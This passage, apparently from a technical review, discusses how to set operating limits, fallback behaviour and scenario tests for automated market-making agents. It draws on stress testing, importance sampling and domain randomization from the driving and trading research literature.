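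| Data delay | At most 50 milliseconds | Exchange timestamps against the local clock | Cancel all quotes and switch to a second data feed |
| Order size | Agent's trades at most 5% of market volume over 5 minutes | Own trades divided by reported volume | Delay or shrink the next order |
| Inventory | At most 2,000 contracts, bought or sold short | Own trades, checked against clearing records | From 1,500, quote only on the side that reduces the position |

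Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into environmental, operational and system-health groups, and the grouping matters for the fallback. Order size and inventory are operational, so the firm can enforce those limits by blocking orders. Volatility, spread and depth are environmental, and the agent can only react to them. Data delay is a system-health parameter and is the hardest to handle because it damages the fallback too. An agent with old prices can't reliably estimate what it would get for the contracts it is trying to sell.

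Six of the attributes have numerical limits. Six tests therefore have exactly one value at its limit (Kaakai and colleagues call these edge cases), and another 57 have two or more. A developer can run all 63. The combinations deserve at least as much attention as the single limits, because high volatility, a wide spread and a thin book tend to occur together.

### What RTS 6 already requires

EU firms already have to set some of these limits. Under Article 8 of RTS 6, before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, how many venues it uses, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. Article 15 requires checks on orders before they leave the firm, including price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market, and maximum order values, volumes and message counts. The firm must also automatically disable a strategy after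 a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff re-enables it. Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

Instrument, venue, order size and inventory therefore have close counterparts in the regulation, while market conditions have a weaker one. Article 15 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as price and liquidity levels change, but RTS 6 doesn't require them to state the volatility or depth at which an algorithm should stop trading. An order for ten contracts at the best price could pass every pre-trade check whether the book holds 5,000 contracts or 50.

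The kill function is also a poor minimal risk condition, because it cancels orders but leaves the position unchanged, roughly like a car stopping in its lane. That may be right when the program is malfunctioning and nobody can trust its next order. But when the program works properly and has left its domain, the kill function disables the one component that could have reduced the position.

A person could take over the position instead, as at level 3 in driving. But RTS 6 allows five seconds for a real-time alert to appear, and the person then has to work out what the agent holds and what the market is doing. Hsu and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people supervising competent automation become slow and disengaged. They suggest that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. This seems right for a market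 maker, if a safe state exists.

### Stopping while holding a position

A car on the hard shoulder still carries some risk, but much less than it did in traffic. A market maker that stops quoting, however, may still be exposed to large losses. If it holds 2,000 contracts at the prices of the 2010 sale, its position is worth about $109 million, and it loses about $1.1 million with every further 1% fall in price.

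Selling takes time. If the agent holds I contracts and limits itself to a share p of a market that trades V contracts a minute, it needs

t = I / (p × V)

minutes. With 2,000 contracts, a 5% share and 10,000 contracts a minute, that is four minutes. In a fast market the price range could go from the 0.25% warning to the 0.4% limit in seconds. An agent that can count on only one minute's warning could sell 500 contracts in that time. The sample limits are therefore inconsistent, because the inventory limit allows a position that the order-size limit prevents the agent from closing in time. (The formula may also be too optimistic in a crash, since the volume of 2010 was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb.)

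Under SAE International's definition, a minimal risk condition only has to reduce risk, so a trading agent could reach one without closing its whole position. It could have no open orders and a position small enough for the firm to hold through the worst fall it plans for. A firm willing to lose $2 million in a 10% fall could keep about 365 contracts. Cutting a position of 2,000 contracts to that size would still take more than three minutes. Offsetting the position in a linked market might be quicker, although in 2010 the disruption spread from the futures to the shares.

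The agent's departure also affects everyone else in the market, because its buy orders disappear. The agent could leave in stages, as in the table, where it first halves the size of its quotes and then accepts only trades that reduce its position. ISO's degraded mode is a precedent for an automated system giving up part of its function in an orderly way, but the example of a car slowing down in rain doesn't show whether smaller quotes steady a market. The official account of the Flash Crash supports the claim that withdrawal made things worse, but it doesn't test whether withdrawing in stages would help.

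A developer could test a staged exit by running the Flash Crash scenario over many seeds with two versions of the agent, one that leaves at once and one that leaves in stages, and comparing the lowest price and the agent's losses. The staged version would probably lose more if prices kept falling, because it would keep buying for longer. Its firm would bear those losses, while most of the benefit would go to other participants, so firms may be reluctant to choose it even if it works.

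The other reply is to test the unwinding itself. Hsu and colleagues want evidence for a T4 agent to cover everything from halting dangerous actions to full recovery, and they would let a firm run the tests itself or have an independent assessor run them. A test of the market maker would start with the agent holding 2,000 contracts in a market already at the boundary of its operational design domain. It would measure how long the agent takes to reach its minimal risk condition, what that costs and how far its selling lowers the price. This needs a reactive simulator, because a replay would make the fallback look much safer than it is. The draft supports requiring such tests but reports no results from them.

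### Leaving at the same time

Heavy rain could take many automated cars outside their operational design domains at once. If they all pulled over, they would disrupt traffic but would not make the rain heavier. In a market, each participant that withdraws makes the order book thinner, which can push the remaining participants outside their own domains.

Suppose that ten market makers each supply a tenth of the orders in the book, and that a large sale lowers the price by s when all ten are present. As a simplification, let the fall be inversely proportional to the remaining depth. Once k of them have left, it is

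s / (1 − k/10).

If s is 0.5% and all ten firms share a threshold of 0.5%, they all leave and the book is empty. Giving the firms different thresholds can prevent this if the thresholds are far enough apart. If they are spaced 0.05 percentage points apart, from 0.5% to 0.95%, the first departure increases the fall to 0.56%, which exceeds the second threshold of 0.55%, and the rest follow. If they are 0.1 points apart, the second threshold is 0.6%, so the other nine firms stay. But even with the wider spacing, a sale that would lower the price by 0.8% at full depth empties the book.

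By this arithmetic, varied thresholds help only if the gaps between them are large compared with the effect of each departure, and only up to a certain size of sale. Staged reduction also has a weakness. If all ten firms halve their quotes at the same moment, the fall doubles. In the sample domain they do this when the fall reaches 0.25%, which makes it 0.5% and takes every firm past the 0.4% limit. An agent with those two limits might do well when tested alone, but the limits would be dangerous if every market maker adopted them.

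Firms have little reason to spread out their thresholds on their own, since the last to leave keeps buying after the others have stopped. They may also end up with similar thresholds by accident. Hsu and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a firm builds many agents on one platform, where a fault in a shared template appears in every agent but in none of their individual profiles. Shared thresholds would be just as hard to see from a single profile. A supervisor who collected the profiles of all market makers could look for clusters, which would require much less than Cliff's simulation of the whole market. However, a list of thresholds alone would not show how severe a joint withdrawal would be.

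### When the agent moves its own boundary

A market maker's own quotes affect the depth and spread used to define its domain. Suppose the domain requires a depth of at least 700 contracts on each side of the book, counting everyone's orders. Other participants have 600 on each side and the agent has 300, so the market is inside the domain with 900. If the agent cancels its quotes because of a brief data delay, the depth drops to 600, and the agent can't return when its data recovers, even though nothing else has changed.

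The sample domain avoids this by leaving out the agent's own orders, which is easy because the agent has a record of them. Leaving out other traders' reactions to those orders is much harder. If the agent sells 500 contracts and other market makers respond by lowering their prices, the agent caused part of the measured volatility, and the live data doesn't show how much.

The fallback can make this worse. When the price range reaches 0.4%, the agent starts to sell its position, the selling lowers the price further, and the range stays above the limit. Applying the order-size limit to the fallback as well would slow this down, but the agent would take longer to exit. A stricter condition for returning, similar to ISO's limits with a duration, would also help. The agent might leave at 0.4% and return only when the range has stayed below 0.2% for two minutes. That would stop it from switching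 on and off around a single value, but its orders would be missing from the book for longer.

Ordinary engineering reasoning supports both measures, and a developer can check them by running the boundary scenarios with and without the agent. If the market crosses the 0.4% limit in 30% of runs with the agent and 10% without it, the agent accounts for most of the crossings, and the firm should reduce the agent's orders before it adjusts the thresholds. A simulator in which prices barely respond to orders would show no difference between the two sets of runs, even if the agent would disrupt a real market.

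## Can scenario tests yield a failure rate for a trading agent?

A market maker that breaks its limits in 30% of a developer's simulated runs may not break them on 30% of trading days, because the developer chose the runs and probably chose difficult ones. To turn such results into a failure rate, the developer also needs the exposure distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in real operation.

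*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes a system break a stated requirement, from failure probability estimation, which predicts how often the system would break the requirement in use. Falsification needs only a simulator and a requirement, but the failure probability depends on how likely each disturbance is.

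### Searching for a failure

Random search is slow to find failures in a good system because nearly every run passes. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program, called the solver, to look for the most likely path to failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the solver chooses what the environment does next, and the simulator carries this out and lets the system under test respond. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the solver's choice and whether a failure has occurred. The solver receives a higher reward for reaching a failure and for using likely events to get there.

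The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports several categories of near mid-air collision found in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The results became part of the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

For a trading agent, the solver would control the other participants and search for ways to make the agent exceed its limit of 2,000 contracts. It could speed up a large seller, make a liquidity provider cancel its orders or delay the agent's data. Without a reward for likelihood, it would soon produce failures of little use, such as one in which every other trader cancels every order at the same instant. The search therefore needs an exposure distribution, but a rough one is enough if it ranks plausible sequences above absurd ones.

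Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while the solver adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Two thousand runs with random errors produced no collisions, while adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous errors, produced collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but they were more varied and resulted from much less improbable errors.

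Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, because both methods choose errors to cause collisions. Warner and colleagues also assumed a distribution of sensor errors rather than measuring real ones, and meant it as an upper limit on what a sensor within its specification would produce. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that this kind of search, called falsification, tends to converge on a single failure, so a developer who fixes it still doesn't know how many others remain.

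Banks do something similar, called reverse stress testing. An ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a given scenario, whereas a reverse stress test starts with the loss and looks for the combination of market moves most consistent with it and with past relationships between the markets, as *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) explains. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017) describes the exercise as a regulatory requirement for individual institutions in the UK and the EU. Some banks construct the scenario by expert judgement, while others use an explicit probability model, according to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026).

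A firm could ask what would cost its market maker $5 million. At 2010 prices, a 4.6% fall would cause that loss if the agent held its full 2,000 contracts, and a 2% fall would cause it if a counting error had let the agent build up about 4,600. The second case is useful because nobody would have found it by starting from a list of market crashes. But a bank can apply a shock to the portfolio it holds today, whereas a trading agent changes its holdings during the crash. The firm would therefore have to search over sequences of events in a reactive simulator, which is close to adaptive stress testing.

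### Waiting for 30,000 quiet days

Suppose the firm wants to show that its agent causes fewer than one disorderly event per 10,000 trading days, where "disorderly" might be defined as the agent's own orders moving the price by more than 1% within a minute. The RAND mileage formula also applies, with independent trading days in place of miles. At 95% confidence, the number of event-free days needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 days, or 119 years at 252 trading days a year.

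A car company can gather enough test data sooner by putting more cars on the road. A trading firm gains much less from running 100 copies of its agent in 100 markets, because markets often have bad days together. On the days that matter most, the 100 results may provide little more information than one independent observation.

A simulator can run 30,000 days faster than real time, but the developer's assumptions determine how often markets are stressed in those days. It would also spend nearly all its computing time on quiet days.

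### Testing more crises than really occur

Importance sampling lets the developer test mostly stressed days and correct for it afterwards. If p(x) is the exposure distribution and q(x) is the distribution used in the test, the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. A failure in conditions that the developer tests ten times too often counts for a tenth.

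The table shows an invented example with 2,000 simulated days. The developer assumes one day in 500 is stressed, but makes half of the simulated days stressed.

| | Calm days | Stressed days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of real days (p) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of test runs (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure (p/q) | 1.996 | 0.004 |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 0 | 40 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0 | 0.8 per 10,000 days |

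The estimate of 0.8 events per 10,000 days meets the target, but the zero for calm days is weakly supported. By the rule of three, 1,000 calm runs without a failure only show that the rate on calm days is below about 30 per 10,000. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per 10,000 would take 300,000 calm runs. Importance sampling saves effort only if the failures are concentrated where the developer looks for them.

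Driving researchers have used the method to greatly reduce the number of tests they need. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues started with a simulator of ordinary traffic built from recorded driving. They trained a neural network to set the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and rewarded it more for larger reductions in the variance of the weighted crash estimate. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in one of their experiments. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments, 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data.

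On a simulated two-lane motorway, they needed about 91,000 tests to reach a precision that would have taken 190 million in ordinary traffic, a saving of about 2,100 times. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough and the saving was on the order of 100,000 times. This is the source of the paper's claim that the method is a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. (The comparison counts tests, not the computing needed to train the network.)

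Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as an estimate from testing in their simulated ordinary traffic. The weights can't correct for any differences between that traffic and real traffic.

The saving also depends on making only one vehicle misbehave, at a few selected moments, while all the others drive normally. This keeps the weights manageable. According to the paper, the variance of most earlier methods grows exponentially with the number of variables. A flash crash is harder to cause by changing one participant, because it takes a large seller and several liquidity providers who withdraw. A developer could probably avoid some of this difficulty by making only large sales more frequent and letting the other simulated traders respond as usual.

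Later work has made failures easier to generate. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21% of the sensor errors that a generative model produced led to collisions. The exposure distribution is still a problem. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that classical importance sampling requires an explicit probability model, which is rarely available in realistic testing.

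Several of the researchers behind the *Nature* article have since worked on that model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, then adjusts the frequency of such errors until the mix of simulated crashes matches real statistics. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for the simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The match is impressive, but it is partly a result of the adjustment, which was designed to produce it.

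They used this traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate is credible, but Autoware crashes too often to be a demanding test of importance sampling. About 96 crashes are enough to estimate a rate to within 20%, as in the RAND calculation, and Autoware would have had that many in 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic.

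### When the exposure distribution is wrong

The trading estimate of 0.8 events per 10,000 days assumes that one day in 500 is stressed. If the real figure is one in 100, stressed days are five times as common as p implies and contribute five times as much to the failure rate. The agent then causes four events per 10,000 days, or about one every ten years instead of one every fifty. It misses the target, and the test results would not reveal the error in p.

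With 40 failures in 1,000 stressed runs, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 events per 10,000 days. More simulations could make this range arbitrarily narrow, but it would still be centred on the wrong number.

A fivefold error is easy to make because independent market crises are rare. Suppose 20 years of records contain ten stressed days, which matches the assumed rate of one in 500, but all ten belong to two episodes. The developer then has only two independent observations. If episodes arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.24 to 7.2 episodes per 20 years, so the true frequency could be up to 3.6 times the observed one. With only one episode on record, it could be up to 5.6 times the observed frequency.

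The records may also reflect market conditions that no longer exist. If an exchange introduces a trading halt after a crash, the record of that crash shows how traders behaved without the halt. A developer who discards old data has too few crises to estimate how often they occur, while one who keeps it estimates their frequency under rules that no longer apply.

The frequency of stressed days also depends on who is trading. In the earlier example of ten equal market makers, a sale that lowers the price by 0.5% when all ten are present lowers it by 0.71% when three have left the business. Sales of the same size and frequency then produce more stressed days. The agent under test is also a participant, so deploying it changes p, and counterparties may adapt to it.

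In a reactive simulator, p is harder to get right than the two-regime example suggests. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both calculate p as a product over time steps of the probability that the other vehicles act as they do, given the current state of the traffic. The market equivalent is the probability of each order and cancellation, given the state of the book. Because these probabilities are multiplied, small errors compound. If a crash depends on 20 decisions by other traders, and each is 10% more likely than the model assumes, the sequence is 6.7 times as likely as the model implies.

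Exposure distributions shift in driving too. A fleet that moves from suburban streets to a city centre meets more cyclists and more unprotected turns. *X4Val* (2026) treats Germany as a new deployment domain where a developer must estimate performance from limited local testing. Even the human benchmark varies, from 1.9 crashes per million miles in Feng and colleagues to 3.0 in Liu and colleagues. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists sparse crash data and biased simulated behaviour among the field's current problems. But crashes between human drivers are common enough that a whole state's records can be used to check the simulated crash rate and mix of crash types, whereas no market has had enough flash crashes for a similar check.

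### Doubts about the driving tests themselves

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many driving tests don't support the conclusions people draw from them. One problem is false rejection, where a system fails a test it could not have passed. In a manual analysis they cite, other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents that one test generator produced. Similarly, Warner and colleagues found that the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the nine collisions from the generative model. The opposite error is false acceptance, where a car passes only because nothing required it to react.

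According to the critique, importance sampling is a valid technique, but failure rates are a problem when testers publish them without showing how their mix of tests relates to real frequencies. Duplicate scenarios can also distort a count. One tool generated 52 scenarios that ended in accidents, but only four were distinct.

Li and colleagues would not count a crash against an automated car if another driver had run a stop sign. Liu and colleagues do count a collision with a virtual car that ran a red light, and say that a more cautious system could have avoided it. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A crash rate should include reckless drivers at their real frequency, because passengers are hurt whoever is at fault. But a test of competence should require only what a competent driver could manage. A trading firm would likewise have to decide whether to count losses caused by illegal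 spoofing.

Their more worrying finding is that five of the eight open autopilots they tested could pass a hard test but fail an easier one. Most stress testing assumes that a system which passes a hard test will also pass easier ones, and they call such a system rational. A trading agent could easily lack this property too. With the sample limits from the previous section, the market maker might pass a test with a crash of 1% a minute but fail one with a slide of 0.3% a minute. It stops adding to its position when the price range over a minute reaches 0.4%, which happens almost at once in the crash. In the slide, it never reaches that limit and can keep buying until it holds 1,500 contracts.

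All eight autopilots also behaved inconsistently when a test began partway through a manoeuvre. Apollo, one of the eight, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. This casts some doubt on tests that begin with a trading agent already holding 2,000 contracts. An agent whose decisions depend on recent history may sell the contracts differently if it has just bought them in a falling market.

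The paper concludes that strong guarantees are currently impossible and that developers should design autopilots to be testable. The eight systems are open, so the figures may not apply to commercial software, but the two assumptions are worth checking for any agent.

### Claims that don't need the exposure distribution

A reproducible failure is useful whatever its frequency. While testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues found that it could get stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. They reported the fault, and the developers fixed it without needing to know how often it would occur. A trading firm could do the same if it recorded the scenario, the random seed and the versions of the agent and simulator. It should also check that a reasonable agent could have passed, to avoid wrongly rejecting the agent it tested.

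Scenario tests can also compare two versions of an agent when the exposure distribution is unknown. If the new version fails no more often than the old one in each condition, its average failure rate is no higher under any distribution over those conditions. This holds only if both versions face the same distribution. A new version that withdraws earlier might make stressed days more common, and the conclusion would then no longer follow.

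A developer can also bound the agent's failure rate within a named scenario. If the agent passes 1,000 independent runs of the Flash Crash scenario, its failure rate in that scenario is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, given the simulator and the stated way of drawing parameter values. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) shows how to obtain such a bound with fewer runs by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. The bound still depends on a distribution, but the developer chooses and publishes it without claiming to have measured it in the market.

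Finally, the developer can work out how common stressed days would have to be for the agent to miss its target. In the example, the agent fails on 4% of stressed days. If it never fails on calm days, it meets the target of less than one failure per 10,000 days only if fewer than one day in 400 is stressed. Allowing for sampling error in the 4% lowers that limit to about one day in 540. A supervisor who expects stressed days more often than that can reject the claim that the agent meets its target without rerunning the tests.

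## Does domain randomization make trading agents more robust?

Domain randomization changes the simulator's parameters from one training episode to the next so that the agent can't rely on any single setting. It is meant to prevent some of the weaknesses that scenario tests look for in existing agents. Roboticists have used it to train policies entirely in simulation that then work on physical machines. The trading results come only from simulators and recorded data, and they are mixed. Random parameters made profits much steadier in one experiment and barely changed them in another, while training against an adversary that chose the parameters made profits steadier in both.

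### How the method works

A market simulator has parameters such as volatility and the rate at which orders arrive. Write θ for a complete set of them. The developer chooses a distribution ρ, often uniform over a range for each parameter. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws θ from ρ and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward,

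J(π) = E_{θ ~ ρ} [ E_{τ ~ p(τ | π, θ)} [ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ] ],

where τ is the course of one episode, H is its number of steps and r₁ to r_H are the rewards. The inner average covers the luck within one market, and the outer average covers the different markets. The agent never sees θ, because it would otherwise come to depend on numbers that no real exchange publishes.

The distribution ρ does not have to match real frequencies, although it resembles the exposure distribution used to estimate a failure rate. A developer may want far more crises in training than occur in reality. Importance sampling would correct for this with weights, but the training objective has none, so the agent learns to trade in a world with that many crises.

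*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with older methods from robust control, which draw a set of environments once and keep it throughout. Tobin and colleagues popularised drawing new environments during training in 2017 for robots that handle objects, and Peng and colleagues applied the method to the physics of a robot arm in 2018. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) mentions uses in autonomous driving and describes an early version of OpenAI's robot hand, whose simulator varied friction and the object's appearance. OpenAI's 2019 hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube, trained on ranges of variation that widened automatically as it improved. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has since applied random perturbations to software agents that use tools.

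### What an agent can infer about hidden parameters

Chen and colleagues asked why such a simple method works at all. They represent the simulator as a set of M Markov decision processes, which are models where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each episode uses one of them, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The real environment is also one of the M. They assume that training finds the best possible policy for the average, and ask how much reward it loses compared with a policy designed for the real environment. (They call this loss the sim-to-real gap, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

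Their upper bound on the loss over H steps is of the order of

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)),

where D limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. If an episode is four times as long, the bound roughly doubles, so the loss per step halves. If every two models respond measurably differently to at least one action, the bound grows only with powers of log H. Chen and colleagues also prove that without such a difference no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of √(DMH).

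The loss per step can shrink because a policy with memory can identify which model it is in and adapt to it, whereas a policy without memory has to make the same compromise between models throughout.

In a standard model of market making, published by Avellaneda and Stoikov in 2008, a quote at distance d from the mid-price (the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices) trades at the rate A × exp(−kd). Here A is the rate at which market orders arrive, and k determines how fast the chance of a trade falls with distance. An agent could estimate k by counting its trades. If A is 140 and d is 0.667, it would expect about 66 trades on each side per episode when k is 1.125, but only 40 when k is 1.875. After a tenth of the episode, it would have about seven trades or four on each side, a difference that could easily be chance, but by the end the difference would be fairly clear. An agent that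 observes only the time and its current holding can't estimate k this way, because 66 purchases and 66 sales leave the same holding as 40 of each.

If A is hidden as well, memory alone isn't enough to tell such markets apart. At that distance, a market with A = 105 and k = 1.125 produces the same rate of trades as one with A = 140 and k = 1.56. The agent would have to quote at another distance for a while to distinguish them, which costs it some revenue.

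The assumptions behind the bounds are demanding for a market:

- The real environment has to be in the set. A simulator without a mechanism that matters in real trading fails this condition, whatever its parameters.
- The agent has to be able to get back from any state. A robot arm can return to its starting position, but a firm that has lost its capital can't return to the day before. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H.
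- States and actions have to be finite in number. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known bounds of this kind need at least a finite set of actions. That is less of a problem on a real exchange, where prices move in fixed steps, than in market models with continuous quotes.

When parameters vary continuously, the set of models is infinite, and the bound is also inversely proportional to the probability that the simulator draws a market close to the real one. Suppose the simulator has six independent parameters, and a draw counts as close only if each falls within a particular tenth of its range. Only one draw in a million is then close, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice, although the trained agent might still do well.

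The analysis also assumes that θ stays constant during an episode. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) shows that training under this assumption can make an agent overconfident. The longer the agent observes a simulated market, the more precisely it can estimate the hidden parameters, and the more it specialises in them. If the real market then changes, the agent is slow to adjust.

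Suppose an agent estimates the trend as the average of all the daily returns it has seen. After 100 days with a return of +1 and 20 days with −1, its estimate is still +0.67, and it needs another 80 days of −1 to reach zero. An estimate that gives each new day a weight of 5% would turn negative 14 days after the returns changed to −1. An agent trained with constant parameters learns to assume that the trend never changes, and the long average is right under that assumption.

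Mueller and colleagues instead let the hidden parameters keep changing during the episode, so that the policy's uncertainty doesn't fade away. They also give the policy some observations before the task starts, so that its uncertainty isn't artificially high at the beginning. In an investment problem where the trend switched from strongly positive to strongly negative, a policy trained with constant parameters earned more before the switch than one trained with changing parameters, but less over the whole period. They also report that policies trained with changing parameters did better at hedging (limiting the risk of a derivative contract) on real market data. In these problems the agent's trades don't affect prices, so the results don't cover the agent's own influence on the market. For a market maker that runs all day, changing parameters seem the better default.

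### Averaging compared with preparing for the worst

Maximising an average is a weak form of robustness. An adversarial version replaces the outer average with a minimum, so the policy maximises its expected reward under the worst θ in the range. A small calculation, made for this reference, shows the difference.

A market maker quotes at distance d and earns revenue in proportion to d × exp(−kd), its profit per trade multiplied by the rate of trades. For a known k, the best distance is 1/k, or 0.667 when k is 1.5. If k is uniform between 1.125 and 1.875, average revenue is proportional to

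[exp(−1.125d) − exp(−1.875d)] / 0.75,

which is highest at d = ln(1.875/1.125) / 0.75 = 0.681. In the worst case k is always 1.875, because a higher k means fewer trades at any distance. The best quote for that case is 1/1.875, or 0.533. The table shows each quote's revenue as a share of the best possible for each k.

| Quote | k = 1.125 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667, best for k = 1.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 97.4% |
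| 0.681, best on average | 96.8% | 99.98% | 96.8% |
| 0.533, best in the worst case | 89.5% | 97.7% | 100% |

Averaging over k barely changes the quote and raises average revenue by only 0.02%. Preparing for the worst case changes the quote by a fifth, moving it closer to the mid-price, because the worst case is a market where customers are very sensitive to price. This lowers revenue by 2.3% at k = 1.5 and by 10.5% at k = 1.125, but raises it by about 3% in the worst market.

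Randomizing A would change nothing here, since A multiplies revenue equally at every distance. So a developer can randomize a parameter over a wide range without making the agent any more robust. The calculation leaves out the main risk of market making, which is that the price moves while the agent holds a position.

### Fixed, random and adversarial markets

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) trained market makers in three kinds of market, using the Avellaneda–Stoikov model with a starting price of 100 and episodes of 200 steps. The fixed market had no price trend (b = 0), with A = 140 and k = 1.5. The random market drew new values for each episode, with b from −5 to 5, A from 105 to 175 and k from 1.125 to 1.875. In the adversarial market, a second learning program that could see the market maker's holding chose the three values at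 every step, within the same ranges, to minimise the market maker's reward.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm. They trained the adversary first, then the market maker against it. The table gives the average and standard deviation of final wealth in the fixed market, with the Sharpe ratio (the average divided by the standard deviation) in brackets.

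| Training | Spooner and Savani | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 (5.57) | 66.8 ± 11.3 (5.93) |
| Random market | 66.7 ± 11.8 (5.65) | 61.0 ± 4.1 (14.79) |
| Adversary controls b, A and k | 65.1 ± 6.7 (9.78) | 57.7 ± 3.5 (16.54) |
| Fixed market, small penalty for holding a position | 66.1 ± 7.4 (8.94) | 64.6 ± 4.4 (14.56) |

In the first experiment, random training made almost no difference because the market maker was rewarded for average wealth. It couldn't see or infer the trend, and upward and downward trends were equally likely, so a position gained as much on average as it lost. The market maker therefore had little reason to avoid large positions.

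The adversary removed that symmetry by learning to push the price down when the market maker held a positive position and up when it held a negative one. A holding of ten units could then lose 50 over an episode, most of what the agent earned. The agent trained against this adversary kept its final holding much closer to zero, with a standard deviation of 1.9 units instead of 7.6. Training against an adversary that controlled only A or only k brought no improvement, which fits the calculation above.

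Spooner and Savani also tested agents in random markets. The variance of final wealth rose by 98.1% for agents trained in the fixed market and by 86.0% for those trained in random ones, so randomization helped only slightly. They report that the adversarially trained agent did better in these tests too.

But the last row of the table weakens the case for an adversary. Training in the fixed market with a small penalty in the reward for holding a position achieved most of the improvement and kept more of the profit. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the penalty produced higher average wealth than random training and nearly the same Sharpe ratio. The adversary's main benefit may therefore be that it discourages large positions without anyone having to choose a penalty, which is useful but narrower than robustness to unknown markets.

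The large benefit of random training in the second experiment is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute differences from the earlier results to the algorithm, the programming language and chance. Incomplete learning may also be part of the explanation, because an agent that had fully learned to maximise average wealth would have been unlikely to give up nearly six units of it. The researchers tested the agents only in the fixed market, so the higher Sharpe ratios show only that the agents became steadier in normal conditions.

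Wang and colleagues then gave their market makers the option of not quoting, or of quoting on one side only. The agents still quoted on both sides at least 96% of the time. Each trade was for a single unit, and no other traders could withdraw, so leaving the market had little value. We therefore can't infer from this result whether an agent would stay in the market during a flash crash.

### Adding clustered orders and price impact

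Real orders arrive in bursts, and trades move prices. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) added both effects to the same model. Each trade temporarily raised the rate of further trades (a Hawkes process) and shifted the mid-price. In 19 test markets, they compared fixed training, random training, Spooner and Savani's adversarial method and their own version of that method. Their main score was the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

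The earlier adversarial method beat random training in only nine of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu blame clustered orders, liquidity and the combination of strong trends with frequent trades, but their result tables suggest that the direction of the price is a simpler explanation. The adversarial method did better in all six markets where the price tended to rise, and random training did better in all five where it tended to fall. The randomly trained agent finished with an average position of about −1.5 units, compared with about −0.5 for the adversarially trained one, and a negative position profits when the price falls. The randomly trained agent's average wealth was 20.9 in the standard market, 15.3 with a rising price and 27.3 with a falling one. Its wins in falling markets were therefore due in large part to an accidental bet that the price would fall.

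(Among the eight markets without a trend, random training did better in the five without price impact and the adversarial method in the three with it.)

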